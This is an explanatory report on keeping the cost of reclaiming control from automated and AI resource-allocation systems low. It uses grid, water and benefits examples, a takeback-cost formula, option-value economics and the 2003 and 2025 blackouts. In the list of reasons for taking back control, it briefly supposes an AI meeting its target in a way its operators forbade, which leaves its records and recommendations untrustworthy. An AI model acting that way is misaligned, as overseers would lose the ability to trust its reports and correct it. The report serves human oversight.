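# Keeping it cheap to take back control from AI systems that allocate resources

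## What has been handed to automated systems, and what taking it back means

Automated resource allocation is the use of software to decide, or help people decide, who gets electricity, water, goods or public money, how much and when. It is much older than modern AI. Grid operators have balanced supply and demand with computers for decades, and waterworks, warehouses and benefit offices also have long-established programs. Some newer systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote, and they often run on a supplier's machines.

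Delegation here means giving an automated system the authority to make or carry out decisions that people made before. Taking back control means moving that authority to people, or to simpler automation that people understand, for as long as necessary. The takeback cost is the disruption this causes, the extra expense of running the service some other way, and any rebuilding. Readiness spending is the money and time an organisation puts in beforehand to reduce this cost. An organisation that delegates usually keeps the legal right to take control back, but the takeback cost may be too high for it to use that right.

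### Degrees of delegation

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability rules for the continent's power grids. In a November 2024 white paper, it sorted AI in grid operations into three modes. In decision support, the software supplies information, such as a forecast, and the operator decides what to do. In co-pilot mode, the software proposes or prepares an action, which the operator approves or rejects. In active control, the software issues the command itself.

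The modes carry over fairly well to other sectors. Decision support and co-pilots are both advisory systems, since a person still takes the action. Active control is closed-loop control, in which the system measures, decides and acts with nobody approving each step. Some typical arrangements, none of which needs machine learning:

- On a power grid, automatic generation control measures the grid's frequency and sends power stations new output targets every few seconds. Nobody could approve these one at a time, so this is closed-loop control.
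- At a water utility, a scheduling program proposes which pumps should fill the reservoirs overnight, when electricity is cheap. The duty operator accepts the schedule or changes it, which makes the program a co-pilot.
- In a supermarket chain's logistics, a replenishment program orders stock from the warehouse every night. A planner sees only the orders that the program flags as unusual.
- In a public budget, a benefits program applies the rules to a claimant's income and household and sets the payment, which goes out without a caseworker looking at it. This is closed-loop control too, though it runs monthly.

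The supermarket doesn't fit NERC's scheme neatly. The planner may block any order, but the program doesn't wait for approval, so in practice it is close to closed-loop control. A co-pilot can also become close to closed-loop control without anyone changing a setting, if the operator has accepted every proposal for a year and stopped checking them.

A label can also mislead when one system feeds another. Every few minutes, a grid's dispatch program chooses the output *pᵢ* of each power station. In simplified form, it minimises total cost, Σ *cᵢpᵢ*, subject to Σ *pᵢ* = *D* and with each *pᵢ* inside the plant's limits, where *cᵢ* is a station's cost per unit of electricity and *D* is expected demand. This is optimisation, since engineers wrote the goal and the constraints and the program learns nothing. But if *D* comes from a machine-learning forecast that the program reads directly, a wrong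 forecast changes how much power stations generate without any operator approving it, even though the forecast is labelled decision support. To know how much an organisation has delegated, one has to trace each system's output to the actions that result from it.

### What is in use, and what is still a trial

Definitions of AI vary so much that any count of AI systems is unreliable. ERCOT, the operator that manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, uses a very broad definition in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It includes any algorithm that performs tasks that usually need human intelligence, arguably including the dispatch program above. Machine learning is the narrower class of systems that improve from data without explicit programming. Generative AI, which includes chatbots, is narrower still.

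By the narrower definition, ERCOT had handed over little by August 2025. It listed two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, and the other flags abnormal movements in market prices. Neither tool sends commands to power stations. ERCOT said machine learning could also offer faster dispatch decisions and real-time recommendations to operators.

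Reports on utilities more generally describe similar uses. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists demand forecasting and maintenance priorities among the applications, and says that outputs that are uneven or can't be audited are holding back wider use. WAMC's *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Wills, in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*, mentions spotting equipment faults, and points power companies to government guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. These jobs are mostly advisory. Conventional software still seems to handle most closed-loop control of pumps, breakers and generators, though the public record is too thin to be sure.

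Regulators lack a full picture as well. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first filings due in 60 days. Afreen (2026), in *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, calls the order one of the first of its kind in the country. It covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Each utility must explain what it uses AI for and whether the model is classical machine learning or generative AI. This inventory will be useful, but it will probably miss much of the older rule-based and optimisation software, which holds much of the delegated authority.

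The state comptroller found that New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*). The audit covered AI governance in general, so it is weak evidence about budgets.

Generative AI in the grid control room was still a research question at the end of 2025. NLR's slide deck *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) discusses whether a chatbot could be trustworthy enough to help operators. In August 2025, ERCOT's reservations about language models included scarce training data from the power industry, missing safety guardrails and a poor fit with physical principles. Models have improved a lot since then, so some of these concerns may be out of date.

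*Cognito Workbook 2026* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for grid operators from Idaho National Laboratory and a consultancy, cites industry data in which only 5% of AI pilot projects deliver lasting value. The figure covers all sectors and measures returns on investment, so it is weak evidence of whether the tools work on a grid. It does suggest that control will be hardest to take back from the few systems that succeeded, because a pilot that nobody relies on is easy to switch off.

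NERC's later work gives AI modest attention. For its *RISC ERO Reliability Risk Priorities Report* (2025), a committee surveyed the industry about threats to the grid. Respondents named AI governance and the disruption of cloud services among emerging risks missing from the list they were given, but the committee included neither in the five risk areas it discussed in full. NERC's mandatory security standards mostly predate generative AI, and a practitioner writing on Energy Central, an industry website, notes that they neither permit nor forbid it.

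### Four meanings of taking back control

People use "taking back control" for acts that differ enormously in cost. The water utility's pump scheduler shows the range.

The smallest way to take back control is to override one decision. For example, an operator might start a different pump by hand because a crew is repairing a water main that night. This takes a few minutes, and the scheduler runs as usual in the morning.

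Switching the system off is a larger step, because something else must then run the service. This fallback may be conventional automation, a second system or manual operation (people making the decisions themselves, with or without ordinary tools such as spreadsheets). Suppose it consists of float switches that start a pump whenever a reservoir drops below a set level. Water keeps flowing, but the electricity bill goes up because the pumps now run even when electricity is expensive.

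Running without the scheduler for months creates work that a weekend without it would not. Staff have to reset the levels when summer demand arrives, cover the nights, and plan maintenance around pumps that no longer follow a timetable. This work may look trivial on any one day, but it adds up and takes staff away from other tasks.

Replacement means buying or building another system, moving the data to it and testing it before anyone relies on it. The utility may have to keep the old scheduler running in the meantime, even when its faults are the reason for replacing it.

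So a utility that overrides its scheduler every week has good evidence about overrides and almost none about whether it could last a summer. Which of the four acts it will need depends on what goes wrong:

- A fault, such as a failed server or a software bug, usually calls for hours or days on the fallback.
- A cyberattack can arrive without notice, and can disable the fallback too if both depend on the same network.
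- Drift sets in when the world moves away from the data that a model learned from. The forecasts get slowly worse and there is no obvious day on which to stop.
- A court may rule that the system is unlawful, in which case the organisation may have to stop using it however well it performs.
- A supplier may go bankrupt, withdraw the product or raise its price beyond reach.
- A new government or board may want a different policy, which the old system cannot carry out.
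- The AI may misbehave, for instance by meeting its target in a way that its operators had forbidden. They then have reason to distrust its recommendations and perhaps any records it produced, just when they need them.

Most planning for failure probably concentrates on faults and cyberattacks because engineers encounter them most often. But court rulings, bankruptcies and policy changes are more likely to require running without the system for months, or replacing it.

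### The right to stop and the ability to stop

Three things make control hard to take back. Staff lose skill when they stop doing the task. Records go missing, so nobody can say which rules the system applied, what data it used or why it was set up that way. Other activities come to depend on the system's speed, which produces tight coupling, where parts affect one another quickly and there is little slack to absorb a delay.

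None of this changes anyone's formal authority. The director of the water utility may still order the scheduler off at any time. But suppose that running without it costs an extra $200,000 a month, and that a fault in it wastes $50,000 a month. The sensible choice is to leave it on until someone repairs the fault. Now suppose that the experienced operators retire, the float switches fall out of repair and the takeback cost rises to $2 million a month. The utility will then tolerate even a fault that wastes $1 million a month, which would previously have justified switching the scheduler off. The supplier can do the same calculation, so it has a stronger position in the next negotiation.

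The central problem is that people can have formal authority to stop a system and still face strong practical pressure to leave it running. A similar problem already affects conventional grid software. NERC reports that operators' older grid-management and market platforms are so difficult and expensive to update that they may delay new kinds of power plant whose services would be useful, or even keep them off the grid. The difficulty and expense of updating software can therefore exclude plants even when nobody has decided to keep them out.

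Not every such pressure is a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may retain effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They are writing about the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but the distinction also applies to a waterworks. A decision right is not effective, however, if the organisation cannot afford to exercise it.

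Some of the pressure is also healthy. If the scheduler saves $150,000 a month compared with the best that skilled people could do, losing that saving is part of the takeback cost, and training won't remove it. The rest of the cost comes from neglect, as with the retired operators and the broken switches, and spending on readiness can reduce it. An organisation that doesn't separate the two will either accept a cost it could have reduced or pay for drills to reduce one that drills can't affect.

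### What older software can teach about AI

Many of the best-documented cases of taking back control involve rule-based software. They are still good evidence about AI on most points, because people come to depend on both kinds of system in much the same way. An operator who no longer plans pump schedules gets worse at planning them, whether a neural network or a set of if-then rules has taken over the job, and lost documents are equally unavailable in both cases. AI differs in three ways, all of which tend to make control harder to take back.

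One is opacity. With patience, an engineer can read a rule-based program and write out its rules as instructions for staff. ERCOT describes deep-learning systems (neural networks with many layers) as often operating as "black boxes" that give results without clear reasons. It also describes partial remedies, such as SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP helps an operator judge a forecast, but it doesn't give a person a procedure to follow once the model is off. The difference from older software is one of degree. Decision trees are machine learning and fairly easy to read, while an old benefits program with thirty years of amendments may be too complicated for any of its staff to understand. Poor record-keeping makes opacity worse. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

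AI models also change often, and an outside supplier may make the change. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article from the security consultancy AMPYX CYBER, describes how a utility can miss such a change. NERC's rules require utilities to keep a baseline, a record of the approved configuration of their control-related computers, and to manage departures from it. But a supplier can alter an AI tool's behaviour by updating the model behind it without touching anything in the baseline, so the utility's change process may never catch the update. Staff who practised with an earlier version may then misunderstand what they would be taking over. Conventional software is updated too, but a utility can more easily test what a changed rule does.

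AI services can also differ from older controllers in where they run. A pump controller from the 1990s sits in a cabinet on site and keeps working if its maker closes. An AI service may run in a supplier's data centre, so the utility needs the supplier's cooperation and a working connection just to continue normal operation. Large technology companies are already involved in forecasting. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google on forecasting, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. If many utilities come to rely on the same few models, they may also have to resort to their fallbacks on the same day. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that failures can become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. Correlated failures would undermine the common assumption in emergency planning that a neighbouring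 utility will have staff to lend.

A growing share of operational technology, including systems run by third-party operators, falls outside the stricter tiers of NERC's security standards, according to Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice-president quoted by the American Public Power Association. Kim was speaking about grid security as a whole, not AI in particular. A utility that buys its forecasts or control decisions as a service should therefore check which of its supplier's duties are required by regulation and which exist only if the contract includes them.

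## Estimating the cost of taking control back

Whether an organisation can afford to use its right to stop a system is partly a matter of arithmetic. A rough estimate of the takeback cost needs five numbers:

*C* = *G* × *L* + *R* × *D* + *B*

*C* is the cost of taking control back. *G* is the number of days of disruption before the fallback runs the service acceptably, and *L* is the loss on each of those days. *R* is the extra running cost per day without the system, and *D* is the number of days without it. *B* is the one-off cost of rehiring, retraining and rebuilding records.

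In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he advised that when nobody knows this cost in advance, it is better to choose options with low fixed costs, because less is lost if the decision proves wrong.

### Finding the five numbers

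*L* is usually the easiest to find, because past outages leave bills for overtime, emergency supplies, penalties and compensation. A day at half service can count as half a day of disruption. *L* should exclude any cost already in *R*, such as overtime, so that the estimate doesn't count it twice.

Engineers can calculate *R* by replaying old data. They take a past month's demand and prices, work out what the service would have cost under the fallback's rules, subtract the actual bill and add any extra wages. One month isn't enough if costs vary with the season.

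*D* depends on why the organisation is taking control back, so it makes sense to estimate it separately for each cause. If a failed server takes three days and a bankrupt supplier takes nine months, the average is far from both. Where the system needs replacing, the organisation's own record of late software projects is a better guide than a new supplier's promised delivery date.

*G* and *B* are usually guesses. *G* tends to come from a recovery plan that nobody has carried out, and only a drill or a real emergency can provide a measurement. For *B*, recruiters and trainers will give quotes, but nobody can price rebuilding the records before knowing which ones are missing. A low and a high estimate for *B* therefore reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure. Pindyck (1990) observes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that the costs of hiring, training and firing make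 investment in workers partly irreversible. A utility that lets its experienced operators go can't recover what it spent on training them and must pay again to train their successors.

### A worked example

A hypothetical water utility uses AI to schedule its pumps. It expects that a serious takeback of control would leave it without the scheduler for 90 days. The table compares the utility after years of neglect with the same utility after it has trained operators, maintained its fallback and kept its records.

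| | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| *G*, days of disruption | 20 | 1 |
| *L*, loss per day of disruption | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| *R*, extra running cost per day | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| *D*, days without the scheduler | 90 | 90 |
| *B*, rehiring, retraining and records | £500,000 | £50,000 |
| ***C*, takeback cost** | **£1.46 million** | **£440,000** |

Taking control back costs the unprepared utility £600,000 in disruption, £360,000 in extra running costs and £500,000 in rebuilding. Preparation saves £1.02 million each time the utility takes control back. If the chance of that is 5% in any year, preparation is worth up to £51,000 a year (5% of £1.02 million).

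That ceiling is proportional to the 5%, which is probably the weakest number here. At 2% the ceiling falls to about £20,000, and at 10% it rises to £102,000. It also covers only the 90-day case. If the scheduler fails for three days about once in five years, the unprepared utility has three days of disruption and the prepared one has one, so preparation saves £60,000 per failure, or another £12,000 a year.

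The example also shows when to stop spending. Of the prepared utility's £440,000, £360,000 is extra running cost, so even perfect drills and records could save only the other £80,000. If the chance of having to take control back is 5% a year, that saving would justify spending only £4,000 a year. A utility in this position would do better to look for a cheaper fallback, such as simple timers that run the pumps when electricity is cheap.

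Running costs also affect who is in control in ordinary times, at least in simulation. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, trained a program to decide when a simulated project should pass between a cheap AI and a more reliable but more expensive human. When they raised the human's fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline, the share of time under human control fell from 76.0% to 13.7% in runs that began under AI control. A higher fee for each handover tended to leave control with whichever side started with it. The percentages don't apply to a waterworks, since Yan and colleagues chose the costs themselves and say that real use would require validating them. But *G* × *L* + *B* works much like their handover fee and plausibly has the same effect.

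Lowering the cost of switching back to people won't by itself return work to them. In the staffing model of *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), once an AI is cheaper than a person after allowing for risk, the work stays with the AI even when switching is free, unless human costs, the AI's risk or the rules change. Spending on readiness to switch back pays off when one of those changes.

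### How much evidence justifies switching off

The estimate has another use, which is arguably more important than setting a budget. Suppose that engineers suspect a serious fault in the scheduler but can't be sure. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real and *H* the harm it would do. Leaving the scheduler on has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and switching it off costs *C* whether or not the fault is real. Switching off is therefore worthwhile when

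*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*.

Users of weather forecasts have long had the same rule. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) states that a precaution is worth taking when the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If evacuating a town costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent in a storm, the governor should evacuate the town when the probability of the storm is above 10%.

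Suppose the suspected fault would do £5 million of harm. The unprepared utility should switch off only if it is at least 29% sure that the fault is real (1.46 / 5), while the prepared utility needs to be only about 9% sure (0.44 / 5). When taking back control costs less, people can act on weaker evidence, and early evidence about a fault is usually weak.

Now suppose the engineers put the probability at 20%. The expected harm is then £1 million, so the unprepared utility leaves the scheduler on. The prepared utility switches it off for £440,000 and comes out £560,000 ahead on average. The £51,000 a year excludes this gain because it counts only the takebacks that both versions of the utility would carry out. If a 20% warning came up once every twenty years, readiness would be worth another £28,000 a year.

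The simple rule makes strong assumptions, including that switching off prevents all the harm. If half the damage has already happened, both thresholds double. The rule also assumes that a utility that leaves a faulty scheduler running never pays for a takeback later. In practice, it probably pays for both the harm and the takeback. Adding *C* to the harm lowers the thresholds to about 23% and 8%, so the unprepared utility should switch off somewhat sooner than the simple rule implies.

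Acting on weak evidence also produces many false alarms. A utility that switches off at a 9% probability of a fault will find no fault more than nine times out of ten. The arithmetic already allows for these false alarms, but people may not tolerate them. Roulston and Smith extend the weather rule to a public that follows a warning only with some probability. If that probability is fixed, the threshold stays the same, because the expected benefit and cost of a warning fall by the same proportion. But if each false alarm makes the duty operators less likely to obey the next instruction, it may be better to wait for somewhat stronger evidence than *C* / *H* requires.

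### Option value

The 20% warning is an example of option value, which economists have studied since the 1970s. When the future is uncertain, an arrangement that people can undo is worth more than an otherwise identical one that they can't, and option value is the difference.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for a tract of wild land. Developing the land is irreversible, whereas preserving it leaves both choices open for next year, when its owner will know more about what each is worth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model. Let *V*₀ be next year's benefit if the land is still wild and *V*₁ the benefit if someone has developed it. The option value is

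E[max(*V*₀, *V*₁)] − max(E[*V*₀], E[*V*₁]),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The left-hand term is what the owner gets on average by learning first and then choosing. The right-hand term is what the owner gets by choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference is never negative, since an owner who learns something can always ignore it. For the water utility, letting the operators and float switches go corresponds to developing the land.

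Planners often skip the left-hand term and work with averages alone. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Planners make the same mistake when their business case for an AI scheduler includes a single forecast of savings and leaves out the chance that the decision will be reversed.

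Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related theory for firms that can postpone an investment. In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price goes up is worth $386, so the option to wait is worth $86.

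The example fits delegation better if the firm can return the factory next year for a full refund. Building now would then be worth about $414, which is more than waiting is worth, because the firm would collect this year's revenue and return the factory if the price fell. A low takeback cost is therefore also an argument for delegating sooner, which should interest people who think readiness slows AI down. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* reports a similar argument by the economist Joshua Gans. Some harms from AI are hard to assess before real use, so slowing its adoption makes little sense if society can reverse the rollout. If society can't reverse it, what people learn from real use may come too late to help.

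Economists have disagreed about whether the two theories measure the same thing. Fisher argued that they are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the Arrow–Fisher–Henry value, which is the value of learning once the decision-maker has chosen to wait, from the Dixit–Pindyck value, which is the net gain from waiting. In the factory example, learning is worth $114 to a firm that waits, but waiting costs it $27 in delayed profit, which leaves the $86 (after rounding). The refund gives the firm the full $114 with no delay. The larger figure is therefore the right one to add to a business case only if keeping the option open doesn't delay the benefits.

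Option value can also be small or zero. It requires uncertainty, some irreversibility and a real prospect of learning something that would change the decision. If the water utility's takeback cost rose above £5 million, switching off wouldn't be justified even if the utility were certain of the fault, so the option would be worth nothing. Time pressure also weakens the case for keeping an option open. Pindyck calculates that if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the revenue it would lose by waiting outweighs the value of what it would learn.

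Another objection is that readiness spending is partly irreversible. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be sunk, for instance when the money buys equipment with only one use. A utility that may drop its scheduler next year might do better to rent backup controllers than to buy them. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later.

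### What the formula leaves out

*L* covers only the utility's own loss, but a day of disruption also hurts other people. A café closes, or a dialysis clinic has to move its patients. Suppose this public harm comes to £100,000 a day. Preparation avoids 19 days of it, so at a 5% yearly chance readiness is worth another £95,000 a year to the public, nearly twice what it is worth to the utility. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) shows more generally, in a model of technology adoption, that firms adopt inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage to society. That is one reason to expect utilities to underspend on readiness.

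However, the switching-off rule should weigh the harm a fault would do to the utility's customers against the harm they would suffer from the disruption of switching off. A utility that ignores the first will switch off too late, and one that ignores the second will switch off too readily.

The formula also leaves out the effect of other organisations needing help at the same time. Suppose four unprepared utilities use the same scheduler, the supplier withdraws it, and all four rely on the same contractor to get their manual controls working. If the contractor needs 20 days for each and can serve only one at a time, the last utility has 80 days of disruption instead of 20. Its takeback cost is then £3.26 million, although its estimate of £1.46 million would have been correct if it were the only utility affected. An estimate should therefore include a case where all the other users need help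 on the same day.

The formula also leaves out growth, which is the hardest omission to notice. It describes one moment, but the takeback cost can rise every year without anyone deciding that it should. Collingridge's best-known argument was that people can control a technology easily only while they know too little about its harms, and that by the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) argue similarly that each step of delegation to AI brings a visible saving and only a diffuse loss of control, so even an arrangement that began as a trial becomes expensive to reverse. Their argument is theoretical, and they present no data.

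Small changes each year can erase the advantage of being prepared. If the prepared utility needed two more days to take over and £45,000 more to rebuild each year, its takeback cost would rise by £105,000 a year, and the increase would not appear on any invoice. After ten years, it would be slightly worse off than the unprepared utility in the table.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model the part of this growth that comes from lost skill. If a person always delegates a fixed share *s* of tasks, skill settles at

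(1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* + Δ*s*),

where 1 is the best possible skill and Δ measures how strongly skill decays without practice. With Δ at 2, the model's default, someone who delegates half the work ends up with a third of full skill. Huang and Vishnoi then let the share change, so that the person delegates more whenever the AI does better. Skill no longer settles in the middle. It heads either for the maximum or for the bottom, depending on how skilled and how reliant the person was at the start. On the way to the bottom, results can be better for a while than they would have been without AI, which hides the loss. A more capable AI makes this outcome likelier, because it draws in people who started with more skill or less reliance.

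The model isn't calibrated to real workers, and measured skill decay is a separate matter. But if the model is even roughly right, good performance by the scheduler gives the utility no reason to think its takeback cost is low. The utility should redo its estimate every year, especially after a year in which the scheduler worked so well that nobody operated the pumps by hand.

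## Deciding how much to delegate when the system moves faster than people

The formula for the takeback cost adds *L* for each day a takeover takes, which makes sense if there is still a service to recover. Some functions cause serious damage before anyone could take over. Before delegating these functions, an organisation has to decide whether people can be the fallback at all.

### Tight coupling

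The main idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the near-disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow described technologies by their interactive complexity, which is the degree to which parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and by their coupling. Once a tightly coupled process has started, it has to finish within a certain period, according to the book summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's website.

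Perrow's signs of tight coupling include work that can't wait, steps that must follow one order, a goal that only one method can reach, and little spare stock, equipment or staff. People in a loosely coupled organisation can often improvise with whatever is available, but in a tightly coupled one, spare capacity exists only if a designer put it there. This matters for delegation because optimisation software tends to remove any spare capacity that its constraints don't protect.

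Perrow concluded that accidents, though perhaps rare, are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique that draws on aerospace accidents, calls this unnecessarily pessimistic. The dispute matters less for delegation than one might expect, because Perrow himself thought coupling could be loosened, as he believed better organisation and equipment had done in air traffic control.

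### Comparing time to harm with takeover time

Coupling is hard to measure directly, but two times capture most of what matters. Time to harm runs from the loss of the automated system until serious damage if nobody acts. Takeover time runs from the decision to take control back until the fallback runs the service acceptably. They start at different moments, since somebody has to notice the failure and decide what to do before a takeover can begin. The test is therefore

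time to notice + time to decide + takeover time < time to harm.

An organisation should apply the test to each function separately, because a single grid control room handles some functions where people have seconds and others where they have weeks. The times below are rough and depend on local conditions.

| Function | Time to harm | A fallback that is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| Holding grid frequency | Seconds | Speed governors on generators, automatic disconnection of some customers |
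| Dispatching generators | Minutes | Generators hold their last targets while operators phone in new ones |
| Keeping water in storage | Hours | Float switches, then operators at the pumps |
| Delivering goods | Days | Planners who repeat last week's orders and correct them |
| Allocating budgets | Months | Staff with last year's budget and a spreadsheet |

The last row describes the whole budget. A household that lives on benefits can be in trouble within days of a missed payment.

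A person can't react fast enough to be the fallback for the first row. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops within seconds. Governors, simple devices that open a generator's valves when it slows, respond before an operator has finished reading the alarm. If that isn't enough, relays disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies. Taking back control from an AI system that balances frequency therefore means returning that control to devices like these. People still have authority over frequency balancing, but they have to use it in advance, by choosing the thresholds and deciding which customers lose power first.

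Some local controllers in this fast layer already run small, pre-trained AI models for tasks such as balancing loads and keeping equipment in a safe state, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. An engineer who installs such a model should keep the simpler controller underneath it in working order, because nothing else can replace the model in time.

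### How a saving can use up the margin

In the middle rows of the table, an organisation can most easily go from passing the test to failing it. In an invented example, a town's water tank holds 12,000 cubic metres of usable water. If the pumps stop, the tank loses a net 2,000 cubic metres an hour, so a full tank lasts six hours. The takeover time is an hour and a half, because an operator has to drive to the pumping station and start the pumps by hand. That leaves four and a half hours to notice the failure, decide what to do and deal with surprises.

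The utility then installs an optimiser to save energy. Pumping takes less energy when the water level is lower, so the optimiser keeps the tank a quarter full. The tank now holds 3,000 cubic metres, which last an hour and a half, exactly the time an operator needs to take over. This leaves no margin, since an operator who notices the failure at once and makes no mistakes will get the pumps going just as the tank runs dry. The loss of margin is hard to notice because customers have had water every day and the only visible change is a lower electricity bill.

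The utility can prevent this by giving the optimiser a minimum level:

minimum volume = net outflow × (time to notice + time to decide + takeover time + safety margin).

The tank should hold at least three hours of supply, which allows half an hour to notice and decide, an hour and a half to take over, and an hour's safety margin. That is 6,000 cubic metres when the town draws 2,000 an hour, and 9,000 on a hot evening when it draws 3,000. The rule should specify hours of supply because a fixed volume runs out sooner when demand is high.

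Engineers can find out what the minimum costs by replaying old data, as they would for the extra running cost *R*. If it adds £60 a day to the electricity bill, that is about £22,000 a year. The utility can then decide whether the margin is worth that much.

### The North American blackout of 2003

Official inquiries have timed a few large failures closely enough to compare with the test. AI caused none of the three described here.

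On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the cost in the United States. The blackout began with FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators relied on software to sound an alarm when equipment changed state or went outside its limits. The software was conventional, and its alarm function had no control over the grid.

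The alarms stopped soon after 14:14, and FirstEnergy had no warning for a failure of the alarm system itself. At 14:41 the main server failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians received automatic pages and restarted the main server by 15:08. They thought they had solved the problem and didn't check with the operators that alarms were arriving.

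Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down between 15:05 and 15:41. A neighbouring utility phoned about trouble on one of them, and a FirstEnergy operator replied that he saw no problem because he had no alarms. It was about 15:42 before an operator told the technicians that something seemed seriously wrong with the system.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57, when a fourth major line failed. That was about 112 minutes after the operators lost their alarms. They were unaware of the problem for the first 88 minutes, which left 24 to act. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for disconnecting customers and could switch off few of them remotely. After the fourth line failed, the blackout spread across the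 region in seven minutes, too fast for people to stop it.

A fallback with a takeover time of one hour would have easily passed the test on paper, but it would have failed in practice because people took so long to notice that the main system had gone silent. A separate alarm for this costs little and might have saved most of those 88 minutes.

Delay also made the repair riskier. Fixing the control system turned out to require a complete restart. Staff discussed one after 15:42 but decided against it, because the grid looked precarious and a restart would have left them with even fewer tools for an unknown time. A restart at 14:15, when the lines were still in service, would have been much less risky.

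FirstEnergy's automatic generation control is a fast function, but losing it twice that afternoon, for about 15 minutes each time, had no apparent ill effects, presumably because the rest of the interconnected grid kept the frequency steady. How soon the loss of a function causes harm depends on what else is keeping the system stable, as well as on how fast the function normally runs.

The 2003 blackout is poor evidence that software is dangerous. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames decisions by people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees clear of the lines. The blackout is better evidence about silent failure, which can happen with AI too. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information whenever the AI misses it. An AI system's failure could be harder to notice than that of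 FirstEnergy's alarms, because the system may keep producing plausible recommendations after it has stopped being right, but the 2003 record provides no evidence either way.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

FirstEnergy's operators had time to act but didn't know they needed it. When the power failed in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators had almost no time. Digital Substation reports that mainland Spain lost its entire supply of 25,638 megawatts and took 16 hours to restore it, while mainland Portugal lost all 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours.

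ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, shows that the final collapse took 24 seconds. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada. At 12:33:16 it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and a second later another 928 across several provinces. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe's, and at 12:33:21 its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

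The trouble was excessive voltage. Generators disconnect themselves when voltage gets too high, and many of them had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an electrical flow that raises or lowers voltage without delivering energy. Each disconnection therefore pushed the voltage higher and set off more. Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped. But Power Magazine explains that Spanish operators switched them by hand and had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

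A fallback has to suit the failure as well as be quick. Both countries' automatic schemes acted fast enough, but in the wrong way. They disconnected customers, which helps when generation falls short of demand. Disconnecting customers doesn't fix high voltage, and can make it worse, because their equipment also absorbs reactive power.

Part of the problem was that voltage control relied on people to act. Requiring a person to approve every action would not have made this grid safer. EPRI, a power industry research institute, also says the lack of automatic switching slowed the response to voltage swings.

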